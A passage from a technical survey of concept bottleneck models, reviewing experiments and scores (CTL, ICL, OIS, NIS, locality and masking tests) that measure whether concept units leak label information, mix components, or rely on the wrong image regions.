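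Consider an experimenter who has labels for only $c_1$ and $c_2$. When the two concepts agree, they determine the task label. When they differ, the task label equals $c_3$, which is equally likely to be either value. The best possible accuracy from the true values of $c_1$ and $c_2$ is therefore 75%, and the best possible AUC is 0.875. A network trained on those true values reached exactly these figures. (The paper puts the maximum accuracy at about 83%, which is too high.) A joint CBM with one unit for $c_1$ and one for $c_2$ reached an AUC of 0.999.

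They then measured how well the output of each unit ranks examples by each component. For the units assigned to $c_1$ and $c_2$, the AUCs were:

| Model | Own component | The other of the two | $c_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three units, all with labels | above 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Two units, no unit for $c_3$ | 0.97–0.98 | 0.64–0.66 | 0.74–0.75 |
| Three units, the third without labels | above 0.999 | 0.59–0.60 | 0.68–0.69 |

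The components are independent, so a clean unit would score 0.5 in the last two columns. The units in the first row score 0.64 to 0.66, so they are impure even with a complete set of labels. Mahinpei and colleagues describe this as entangled components, but information about the label could produce most of this impurity. If a unit separated $c_1$ perfectly and, among examples with the same $c_1$, gave higher outputs when the label was true, its AUC for each of the other components would be 0.625. Information about the label can't explain the results when $c_3$ has no unit, because a unit that held only $c_1$ and the label couldn't reach 0.75 on $c_3$ while staying at 0.97 on $c_1$. These units must also hold information about the missing component.

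An obvious remedy is to add a spare unit with no labels to absorb whatever the other units lack. In the third model, the spare unit's AUC for $c_3$ was 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it doesn't consistently align with the missing component. That is correct, but the average obscures the fact that the unit probably did represent $c_3$ in some runs. Nothing fixes the sign of an unlabelled unit, so it may be high when $c_3$ is false, and an AUC near 0 is then as informative as one near 1. A spread this wide is possible only if many runs ended near one extreme or the other. The other two units still scored almost 0.7 on $c_3$, so adding the spare unit did not keep information about $c_3$ out of them.

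### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, another design meant to keep components apart, adds a layer that removes the correlations between its dimensions and rotates them so that chosen dimensions line up with chosen components. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a network on the digits 1 to 6 to predict whether a digit is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". Most runs aligned only one of the two dimensions well, so the researchers analysed a run in which both had an AUC above 0.9. That run also met the purity criteria from the original concept whitening paper, including low correlation between dimensions.

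They then trained a small convolutional network to predict the components from one dimension at a time. It could predict any of the three components from any of the eight dimensions with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 83% for always answering "no". This is possible because each dimension is a map of activations across the image. The purity criteria reduce the map to a single value, which can look pure while the map still shows the shape of the digit. Removing correlations doesn't prevent this, since two uncorrelated variables can still share a lot of information.

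The experiment provides less evidence about how this particular network makes its predictions, because the network's final layer receives only one average per map and cannot use the shapes that the convolutional network found. The final layer's weights are also a misleading measure of importance. The layer gave "is a 1" a weight of 0.874 and "is a 2" a weight of 0.056, although the two matter equally for the label.

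### Shuffled component labels

The missing-digit experiment depends on an unusual dataset. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), Seokhun Park uses a version that works on any dataset. Park shuffles the component labels among the training images, so that each image gets another image's full set. The class labels stay in place, and the model is retrained with the same settings. The components still occur in realistic combinations, but they are unrelated to the images and the class labels. If a model's predictions depend on what its components mean, its accuracy should fall to chance.

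Park tested four models on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in a hundred classes, where chance is 1%:

| Model | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

The hard CBM and Park's own design, the latent class CBM, both pass on binary values. The latent class CBM also models which components tend to occur together, and the stochastic CBM models correlations between components in a different way. The label-free CBM passes on continuous activations. Its accuracy with the correct component labels was 64.8%, and shuffling the labels did not lower it. On CIFAR-10, it was almost as accurate with shuffled labels as with correct ones, while the latent class and hard CBMs stayed at or near chance.

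The label-free CBM normally filters out unreliable concepts. Park switched this filter off because, after shuffling, it would have discarded every concept. The 65.3% therefore measures how much class information can pass through meaningless units when the filter is off.

Models with binary units also pass the test easily. When the labels are random, the best prediction for every image is the component's overall frequency, so the binary values contain no information about the image. With correct labels, the predictions vary from image to image and can reveal more than which components are present. A score at chance therefore shows only that the units carry no class information when trained on random labels, not that they carry none when trained on correct ones.

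### Random projections in post-hoc CBMs

A post-hoc CBM keeps a pretrained network frozen and adds a layer that projects its activations onto one direction per component. The directions may come from text descriptions, a separate dataset with component labels, or labels that another model produces. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced these directions with random ones in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. On CIFAR-100, post-hoc CBMs with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than the same number of random projections.

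Wang and Paschke also compared their random dictionary phrases with concepts chosen for the task. The middle columns use equal numbers of each:

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random phrases | Chosen concepts | Linear classifier without a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9–91.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 68.5% | 69.0–71.0% | 77.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9–71.1% | 75.3% |
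| CUB | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |

Using meaningful units raised accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on the bird species. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that units are meaningful when the classes are everyday objects, and somewhat better evidence when the classes differ in fine details.

Random projections work because enough independent directions preserve the frozen layer's activations. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the number of directions needed can be smaller than the number of dimensions in the layer, because activations tend to lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions, $m$. If that surface is flat, $m$ random projections are enough to reconstruct the activations exactly, even after an invertible squashing function such as tanh.

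To see what a trained label predictor can hide, Schmalwasser and colleagues used synthetic images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They compared a trained label predictor with the correct rule for turning components into one of 36 classes:

| Source of the component labels | Components right | Classes right, trained predictor | Classes right, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
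| The same, with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Similarity scores from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Detections by Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

All five versions look nearly perfect with the trained predictor, but the last is barely above random guessing when the correct rule is applied to its units instead. Schmalwasser and colleagues treat this as a separate fault from leakage, since a unit can represent the wrong thing without containing anything extra. The first two rows are encouraging for component-trained networks. With true labels on the right kind of images, the units were accurate enough for the correct rule to work, and random labelling errors mostly averaged out. The correct rule can't show whether those units also held extra information.

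### Whether a network uses the extra information

The joint models in the single-finding and missing-component experiments must have used extra information, because they predicted labels from the concept units alone and still beat the limit. But the experimenters had withheld components that the label depends on, so training strongly favored encoding information about those components in the concept units. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be useful in such cases. The results don't establish that a network with a complete set of components relies on leakage to the same extent.

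The other experiments give less evidence about whether a network itself uses the extra information. The AUCs in the three-component experiment and the whitening test show what someone else could extract from a unit. The shuffled-label and random-projection experiments train new models and show how much extra information their design lets through. All of them show that the information is present and that some predictor can use it. That is already a problem for a reference network, because linear probes and CKA respond to whatever the activations contain, whether or not the network's own label predictor uses it.

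Saralajew and colleagues come closer to measuring use. They trained several classifiers to name the species from CUB's original annotations of each photograph instead of the voted labels. The best was right 37.5% of the time. They then trained a joint CBM on the same annotations, along with a concept embedding model, which gives each component a vector as well as a score. Finally, they fitted linear probes to the frozen outputs:

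| Species named correctly | Joint CBM | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|
| By the model itself | 58.2% | 67.5% |
| By a probe on the component scores | 57.2% | 52.2% |
| By a probe on the rounded scores | 52.1% | 38.8% |
| By a probe on the vectors | – | 68.6% |

The CBM's rounded scores identify the species much more often than the true annotations do, so rounding did not remove all of the extra information. Some of what remains may be legitimate, because the annotations are noisy and a network that averages over thousands of them may classify a bird's wing colour more reliably than one crowdworker did. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the middle of a plausible range rather than a strict limit.

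The gap between a model's accuracy and that of a probe on its scores is meant to measure how far the model bypasses the scores. For the concept embedding model, the gap is 15 points, and a probe on the vectors closes it, so the model uses information in the vectors that its component scores don't show. For the CBM, the gap is only one point, which may come from the difference between training a label predictor jointly and fitting one afterwards. Almost everything the CBM uses is in its scores, but those scores contain more than the annotated components, and the probe cannot separate the extra information from the components.

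## Scores for leakage and entanglement

The experiments so far alter the task to reveal leakage, by withholding components, shuffling labels or shrinking the bottleneck to a single unit. A leakage score measures the extra information in a trained network without altering the task. It uses the units' outputs, the true components and the labels.

Component accuracy can't serve as that score. Suppose again that there are two independent components, and that the label $y$ is true if either component is. The unit for $c_1$ outputs 0.1 when both components are false, 0.3 when only $c_2$ is true, and 0.9 whenever $c_1$ is true. Rounding the output always gives the correct value of $c_1$, so accuracy is 100%. But the unrounded output also determines the label, which is false at 0.1 and true at 0.3 or 0.9.

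### Concepts-task and interconcept leakage

Parisini and colleagues compare the information in each unit with the information in its true component. If $\hat c_i$ is the output of unit $i$, its concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{1}{H(y)}\Big(I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\Big)$$

A negative result counts as zero.

As before, $H(y)$ is 0.811 bits, and the true value of $c_1$ provides 0.311 of them. The unit's output determines the label, so it provides all 0.811 bits. The score is therefore $(0.811-0.311)/0.811=0.62$.

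The interconcept leakage score compares two units with each other. It uses a normalised mutual information $N$, which divides by the geometric mean of the two entropies:

$$N(a;b)=\frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}},\qquad \mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=N(\hat c_i;\hat c_j)-N(c_i;c_j)$$

Negative differences again count as zero.

Suppose the second unit outputs exactly $c_2$, which gives it an entropy of 1 bit. The first unit outputs 0.1 and 0.3 a quarter of the time each and 0.9 half the time, so its entropy is $\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot2+\tfrac12\cdot1=1.5$ bits. An output of 0.1 or 0.3 determines $c_2$, while 0.9 leaves its two values equally likely. On average, half a bit of uncertainty about $c_2$ remains, so the two units share half a bit of information. The true components share no information, and the score is $0.5/\sqrt{1.5\times1}=0.41$.

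A model's overall scores are averages over its units and pairs of units. Here the overall CTL is 0.31 because the clean unit scores zero. The ICL is the same for both members of a pair, so it doesn't show which one is leaky.

The two scores also overlap. The leaky unit holds only $c_1$ and the label, but its ICL is 0.41 because the label carries information about $c_2$. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) found a strong positive correlation between CTL and ICL in a CBM that classifies news articles from their text and images. The overlap may explain some of that correlation.

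Trained networks develop such units. Parisini and colleagues trained hard and soft CBMs on the same two-component rule. The soft model with $\lambda=1$ predicted the components with essentially the same accuracy as the hard one, but its outputs for $c_1$ also varied with $c_2$ and the label. At $\lambda=0.01$, those outputs were distributed more like the label than like $c_1$.

### Impurity and disentanglement scores

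Two older scores come from Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation*. For the oracle impurity score (OIS), they train a small helper network for each pair of components to predict $c_j$ from the output of unit $i$. The AUCs of these networks form a matrix $\pi(\hat c,c)$. A second matrix, $\pi(c,c)$, holds the AUCs for predicting $c_j$ from the true value of $c_i$, and the score is the distance between the two:

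$$\mathrm{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\lVert\pi(\hat c,c)-\pi(c,c)\rVert_F$$

In the example, the matrices differ in one entry. The true value of $c_1$ predicts $c_2$ with an AUC of 0.5. The first unit's output predicts it with an AUC of 0.875, if the helper network ranks 0.3 highest and 0.1 lowest. The OIS is therefore 0.375. The table compares this case with two others:

| First unit | Second unit | Accuracy on $c_1$ | CTL of first unit | ICL | OIS |
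|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs 0.1, 0.3 or 0.9 | Clean | 100% | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| A different value for each combination | Clean | 100% | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Outputs $c_2$ | Outputs $c_1$ | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The unit in the second row contains a full extra bit about $c_2$, but its CTL is no higher because the first unit already identified the label. In the last row, the units have swapped components. Each still carries exactly as much label information as the component it should represent, so both leakage scores are zero. The leakage scores are therefore of little use unless component accuracy is high.

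The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information spread over several units. For each component, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues mask every unit whose correlation with that component exceeds a threshold, then measure how well the remaining units together predict the component. They average the AUC over all components and over thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 0.5 means that the remaining units predict the components no better than chance.

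They tested both scores on hand-made representations of five mildly correlated components. In the pure version, each unit takes a random value between 0.95 and 1 if its component is true and between 0 and 0.05 if it is false. In the impure version, they divided each of these ranges into 16 slices, one for each combination of the other four components, so a single unit identifies all five. The scores, as percentages, were:

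| Score | Pure | Impure |
|---|---|---|
| OIS (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| NIS (lower is better) | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 99.99 | 99.50 |

The last two scores come from research on disentanglement and hardly differ between the versions. DCI disentanglement, for instance, is computed from a model that predicts each component from all the units at once. It is high if each unit matters for only one component. If one unit already predicts its own component perfectly, the model doesn't need the others, which is probably why the hidden information barely affects the score.

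The OIS separates the two versions but greatly understates the difference. Different true components predict each other with an AUC of about 0.58. If the helper networks had decoded the slices perfectly, every unit would have predicted every component with an AUC of 1, and the impure version would have scored about 75%. So the networks missed most of the information. Unlike the OIS, the NIS doesn't subtract what correlated components reveal about each other anyway, which may partly explain why even the pure version scores well above 50%.

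Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also used the OIS to compare kinds of supervision. CBMs that pass on probabilities had the lowest scores. Concept whitening, which also trains on component labels, scored as badly as methods without component labels, or worse. A smaller component predictor had a higher OIS and lower component accuracy.

### Scores for the whole bottleneck

A unit may hold extra information about the label that the other true components already provide. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, count only what the full set of true components lacks:

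$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $c$ and $\hat c$ stand for all the true components and all the units, which may be vectors. In the two-component example, the true components determine the label, so $H(y\mid c)$ is zero and so is the leakage, whatever the units contain. If the experimenter has annotated only $c_1$, that component leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the label, which the leaky unit removes. The leakage is then 0.5 bits, the same half bit as in the numerator of the CTL.

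This measure suits incomplete concept sets. For a complete set it is zero by definition, so it is less useful for checking a reference network, where the contents of each unit matter. Parisini and colleagues report that a predictor trained on the true values of all 112 CUB attributes reaches 100% label accuracy. The measure would therefore be about zero for any network on that dataset.

Debole and colleagues take an intermediate approach. They sort the components by their correlation with the label, weakest first, and train two linear classifiers on the first $\ell$ of them, one on true values and one on the units' outputs. If $F^{\mathrm{true}}_\ell$ and $F^{\mathrm{unit}}_\ell$ are the resulting F1 scores for the label,

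$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F^{\mathrm{unit}}_\ell-F^{\mathrm{true}}_\ell,\,0\big)}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\big(1-F^{\mathrm{true}}_\ell\big)}$$

The denominator is the most that the units could gain. This score depends heavily on the order of the components. In the two-component example, both components correlate equally with the label, so the order is arbitrary. If the leaky unit comes first, it predicts the label perfectly, which the true $c_1$ can't do, and the score is 1. If the clean unit comes first, there is no gain at either step and the score is 0.

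An ordinary CBM scored 0.18 for leakage on Shapes3D, 0.10 on CUB and 0.41 on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces where the task was to predict gender from 39 other attributes. Its disentanglement score on Shapes3D was 0.99, so a model can look almost perfectly disentangled and still leak. On CelebA, the units predicted gender better than the true attribute values did, even with all 39 attributes included, so the bottleneck contained information about gender that the annotations lacked.

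Low values are harder to interpret. The label-free CBM scored 0.01 on CUB, although it predicted components far worse than the ordinary CBM and had almost the same label F1 (0.68 against 0.69). With 200 species and a nearly complete set of attributes, the true attribute values soon predict the label better than the units do, and every such gap counts as zero in LEAK.

### Checking the scores against intervention loss

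Parisini and colleagues validated their scores by intervention, replacing all the predicted components with their true values. Their intervention loss is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true components minus the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives true components. A large loss means the model's predictor relied on something the true values lack.

They picked pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy but different intervention loss:

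| Dataset | Models | Component accuracy | Label accuracy | Intervention loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-component data | Soft, $\lambda=5$ | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda=5$ | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, $\lambda=5$ | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| | Logit, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| Shapes3D | Soft, $\lambda=0.1$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| | Soft, $\lambda=0.01$ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

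The three-component data use the rule from the missing-component experiment, in which the label is true if at least two components are true. dSprites contains images of simple shapes. Both Shapes3D models look perfect, but the second gets only about a third of labels right when given the true components. CTL and ICL ranked all three pairs correctly. Each OIS evaluation trains new helper networks, so the score varied too much between evaluations of the same model to separate the pairs.

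They then trained soft and logit CBMs at six to nine values of $\lambda$ and correlated each score with intervention loss. HAM10K is a set of skin-lesion images with 18 annotated features and a benign or malignant label:

| Dataset | CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-component, weakly correlated | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Three-component, strongly correlated | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
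| dSprites, correlated | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, independent | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, correlated | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| HAM10K | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL beats the OIS on every dataset, and its correlation with intervention loss is statistically significant on all eight. ICL does slightly worse than the OIS on three. Based on its squared correlations, CTL accounts for between 24% of the variation in intervention loss (on HAM10K) and 71% (on the independent version of Shapes3D). Parisini and colleagues point out that a high intervention loss in a CBM is a sure sign of leakage, but a low one doesn't rule it out. Some of the mismatch between CTL and intervention loss may therefore be leakage that interventions don't reveal.

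Their other check used hard CBMs, which they treat as leakage-free by construction. CTL and ICL stayed close to zero for these models on every dataset, but the OIS was about as high as for the leaky models in the pairs. The NIS was also high for hard CBMs, and it tended to be lower for the leakier model in a pair.

On CUB, a near-zero CTL for hard units follows from arithmetic. The species determines every voted attribute, so $I(c_i;y)$ equals the attribute's entropy. A yes/no output that is true as often as the attribute has the same entropy, so it can't carry more information about the species. A hard wing-colour unit could respond to the bird's head, or make mistakes that depend on the species, and still have a CTL of zero.

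### Causes of leakage

Parisini and colleagues used CTL and ICL to test four causes of leakage. The first is a low weight $\lambda$ on the component loss. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose but levelled off before reaching zero. At $\lambda$ of about 10 or more, some models failed to learn the label or started to leak more. On the three-component data, only three of five training runs passed 90% label accuracy at each $\lambda$ of 10, 20 and 50.

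An output format that can carry more information than the component needs also contributes to leakage. Logit models leaked more than probability models even at their best setting, and raising $\lambda$ helped them less.

To test incomplete concept sets, they removed components from five datasets, which lowered the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true values to between 66% and 84%. They then trained soft CBMs at three values of $\lambda$ on each dataset. Removing the components increased leakage in 14 of the 15 cases.

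A label predictor that is too simple has a similar effect. When a linear predictor had to learn a nonlinear rule, leakage rose in seven of nine cases because the component predictor had in effect learned part of the rule. A high $\lambda$ generally didn't make up for this.

All of these models were trained jointly. Training a reference network without the label removes three of the causes but not the output format, as the missing-digit experiment showed.

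### Estimating mutual information

Mutual information can be computed by counting when there are only a few discrete outputs. Real units output continuous values, so the scores depend on an estimator. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger method, which infers how closely two variables are related from the distances between each example and its nearest neighbours. Moreau and colleagues wanted a score that could serve as a training penalty, so they replace each example with a small bell curve and add up the curves. Values from different estimators aren't directly comparable.

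Information is harder to estimate for high-dimensional units because examples become sparser and their nearest neighbours farther away as dimensions are added, which causes a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. The CTL formula subtracts the information in a one-dimensional component from the information in the unit. If the unit is a vector of 16 numbers, the two estimates have different biases, so the difference between them may be due to the estimator. Parisini and colleagues therefore don't compute CTL for the vectors of concept embedding models. Instead, they compare $I(\hat c_i;y)/H(y)$ across models with vectors of the same size, which shows which model's vectors hold more label information but not how much of it is excess.

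By that measure, label accuracy in concept embedding models rises with the label information in the vectors and is unrelated to component accuracy. A higher $\lambda$ lowered CTL and ICL for the models' component probabilities, as in an ordinary CBM. But the vectors, which the label predictor uses, then held more information about other components.

Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage with classifiers instead of nearest neighbours. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true components and another to predict it from the true components plus the units, then take the difference in average log loss on held-out data. They tested this on synthetic data in which they controlled how much label information the units contained beyond the components. The estimates moved in the right direction in nearly all settings, and gradient-boosted trees (XGBoost) gave the most stable results.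 A few settings gave negative estimates, although true leakage cannot be negative. Each classifier's loss tends to overestimate the corresponding entropy, so the difference can be too high or too low.

The denominators also affect comparisons. Half a bit of extra label information gave a CTL of 0.62 in the two-component example. With 200 equally common species, $H(y)$ is 7.6 bits, and the same half bit would give a CTL of 0.07. The ICL divides by the entropies of the outputs, which guarantees a value between 0 and 1 only for discrete outputs. The usual entropy formula for continuous variables can give negative values. For example, it gives $\log_2 0.05=-4.3$ bits for a value spread evenly over a range of width 0.05.

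Exact mutual information also ignores how far apart the outputs are. If the leaky unit output 0.299 and 0.300 instead of 0.1 and 0.3, its CTL would still be 0.62. CKA does depend on distances. The original pair of units has a CKA of 0.94 with a perfect reference, and a clean pair whose first unit outputs 0.1 or 0.9 has a CKA of 0.98. So a unit can leak heavily and barely change CKA. A flexible probe on the leaky unit would still recover $c_2$ exactly for half of all inputs.

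### Benchmarks from 2026

Alshami and colleagues computed CTL for six supervised CBMs on three image datasets, averaging over three seeds. Hard models had almost no leakage, and soft models consistently had more. They also propose a purity score based on variation of information, which is $H(Z\mid W)+H(W\mid Z)$ and is zero when each variable determines the other. They turn this distance into an agreement score, find the two units that agree best with each true component, and average the gap between the two units' scores across components. Hard models also did better on purity. The purity score measures whether a component has one clear match among the units, but not whether that match is the unit assigned to it, so two units that had swapped components would still score perfectly.

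Alshami and colleagues' results on PartImageNet, which has only 40 annotated object parts for 158 classes, show how much leakage can contribute to label accuracy. A predictor that received the true parts got about 12% of labels right. The hard CBMs got 9–10% and the soft ones 71–75%, and both kinds predicted the parts with 98–99% accuracy. High component accuracy therefore can't have limited leakage much on this dataset, although Alshami and colleagues suggest that it limits leakage in soft models.

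In Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, the leakage scores cover four architectures on a synthetic image task with an incomplete set of components:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its components. The energy-based CBM appears to be almost free of leakage, but it uses a single encoding of the image both to detect the components and to predict the label. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that until someone corrects a component, the label prediction comes from the image and not from the component predictions. The concept units therefore don't need to carry extra label information.

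The ordinary CBM shows the reverse. Skirzyński and colleagues trained its component predictors without the label, as one would train a reference network, and its CTL was still 0.052. Rounding its component predictions did not change its label accuracy, so the label predictor gained nothing from the extra information. A probe on the raw outputs could still use that information. But the scores come from a single seed, and a value this small could be partly estimation error.

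## Tests of which part of the input a concept unit uses

A concept unit can be accurate and free of leakage and still fail the locality requirement, like the wing-colour unit that responds only to the bird's head. If black wings and black heads always occur together in the data, its output is correct for every photograph. But if someone edited a photograph to make the wings white, the output would stay the same.

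Leakage scores don't use the image, so they can't detect whether a concept unit relies on the wrong part of it. To test this, an experimenter has to trace the unit's output back to particular pixels, or change some pixels and see whether the output changes.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it contributes to a network's output. The simplest method scores a pixel by its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image.

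In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues applied all three methods to CBMs trained on CUB, using training images for which the models had predicted the component correctly. The maps for wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the maps for leg colour missed the leg with every method. This happened in both the independent and joint models, so the label loss can't be the cause.

The maps are weak evidence on their own. They cover only a handful of images, and there is no count of how often a map misses its target. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspected that existing saliency methods are ill-suited to CBMs.

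### Three locality tests

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (final version 2025), Raman and colleagues changed the images instead. Their tests rely on a component's local region, the smallest set of input features that fully determines the component. For wing colour, this would be the pixels that show the wing.

The adversarial test leaves the local region alone and changes everything else so as to move the unit's output as far as possible. The score is the largest change in output, averaged over the $k$ components:

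$$\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ \max_{x'}\ \big|g_j(x')-g_j(x)\big|,\qquad x'=x\ \text{inside the region of component } j$$

(The paper's name for this score is "locality leakage", but it doesn't measure leakage in the sense used so far.)

The swap test replaces the image with a real one that has the same value of the component. The experimenter picks the replacement that changes the output most, then averages that change over the components. The images are realistic, but the component's own region changes too. Two brown wings can look different, so some of the change in output may come from the region the unit should use. The unit that responds to black heads would also pass, because no image in its dataset combines a black head with white wings.

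The masking test covers part of the image with a constant colour. It measures the average change in a unit's output when the mask covers the unit's own region and, separately, when it covers another component's region that doesn't overlap with the unit's. A local unit's output changes a lot in the first case and little in the second.

Raman and colleagues first used simple images with one, two, four or eight positions, each holding a triangle or a square. The components are "is a square" and "is a triangle" for each position. Shapes at different positions are independent, so responding to the wrong position does not help a unit predict its component. They trained convolutional networks with three to seven layers, and all reached perfect accuracy on components and label. Yet the adversarial score was at least 0.4 for every network and above 0.9 for every seven-layer network. Depth mattered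 even when the number of parameters stayed the same, though this did not hold for fully connected networks. Neither weight decay nor adversarial training brought the score below about 0.6 without hurting accuracy.

These scores sound alarming, but adversarial changes can produce images unlike anything in the data. Masking gives a different picture:

| Data | Model | Own region masked | Another region masked |
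|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Ordinary CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| CUB | Ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| COCO | Ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| | Concept embedding model | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

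On the shapes, the ordinary CBM is close to ideal. A unit that responds only to its own position must give some fixed output $p$ when a mask hides that position. The output then changes by $p$ if the component was false and by $1-p$ if it was true, which averages 0.5 when both are equally common. This same seven-layer network had an adversarial score of 1.000. Its units are easy to fool with unnatural images, but on ordinary ones they seem to use the right shape. (The paper's caption says that the masking test was left out for the shapes, although the table reports it, so these figures need some caution.)

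The concept embedding model and the probabilistic CBM had lower adversarial scores on the shapes, 0.72 and 0.64, which is partly why Raman and colleagues recommend such designs. But masking the wrong shape changed these models' outputs almost as much as masking the right one. In a reference network, that is a worse fault than sensitivity to adversarial images.

On CUB, it made almost no difference which body part the mask covered. Raman and colleagues conclude that the networks infer a tail's colour from the head and body. The averages exaggerate the problem somewhat because they include absent attributes, and a unit that correctly outputs a value near 0 should change little when the mask hides the part. But even large masks changed the outputs little for tail attributes that the model predicted with at least 75% confidence, which supports the conclusion. On COCO, which contains photographs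 of everyday scenes and uses the presence of ten kinds of object as components, the ordinary CBM's units depended somewhat more on the correct region.

More varied training data improved results on the swap test. Raman and colleagues trained models on between a quarter and all of the combinations of component values in each dataset. With half the combinations, the score fell to 0.06 on images with eight shapes and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

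They also computed the two impurity scores, OIS and NIS, for networks of different depths trained on two shapes. The OIS stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the NIS between 0.41 and 0.47. Both ranges indicate clean units, although the same networks' adversarial scores varied widely. The impurity scores use only unaltered images, so they cannot detect any dependence that appears only when the image changes.

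### Playing cards and chest X-rays

The early saliency evidence came only from CUB. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) suspected that CUB's labels were the cause of the results. They built a dataset in which every component marked as present is visible in the image.

Each image shows three playing cards. The components are the individual cards, and the label is the hand's rank in three-card poker. One version draws the cards at random from the full deck. A second balances the hand ranks, so some cards appear together more often than others. In a third, class-level version, each of six hand ranks always has the same three cards, with 11 different cards in total. CBMs predicted the cards with over 99.9% accuracy in all three versions.

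Furby and colleagues located the evidence with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They measured how much of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. In the random and balanced versions, the share was between 70% and 80% for most components. In a network with the same architecture but no component loss, it was 30–40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. This comparison makes the result much stronger evidence than the earlier saliency maps. The result also agrees with the masking figures for the ordinary CBM on the shapes.

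In the class-level version, most units failed. The two and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, always together, so the network can't learn from the labels which card is which. The four of clubs appears in two different hands, and its unit did respond mainly to the right card. A component therefore has to appear in enough different combinations for the network to distinguish it from the others, but it doesn't have to be independent of all of them. The impurity scores again reflected little of this, with an OIS of 0.21 for the random version, 0.19 for the balanced one and 0.26 for the class-level one.

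The X-ray evidence is less clear. Furby and colleagues used CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, with 13 observations such as fractures and fluid around the lungs as components. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, so some were wrong. When each image had its own labels, the saliency maps differed between components and often overlapped with the areas that radiologists had outlined. But even for the best component, slightly less than 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the outline. In class-level versions, where each class had a fixed combination of observations, the maps for all the components in an image looked much the same.

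The class-level models still scored higher on some components, including lung opacity. Furby and colleagues explain that if a network uses one region for every component, it will score well on whichever component belongs there. Labels for each image made the units respond to different regions, but not reliably to the right ones.

### Correlated components and class-level labels

Raman and colleagues also have a theorem about why correlation matters. Suppose a network already predicts some components perfectly, and we want to predict component $j$ without looking at its region. We have $s$ rules of the form "if component $i$ has value $r$, then component $j$ has value $q$". Each rule applies to at least a fraction $\beta$ of inputs and is right at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the time when it applies. According to the theorem, some predictor that uses only the other components has an error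 of at most

$$\alpha+(1-\beta)^s$$

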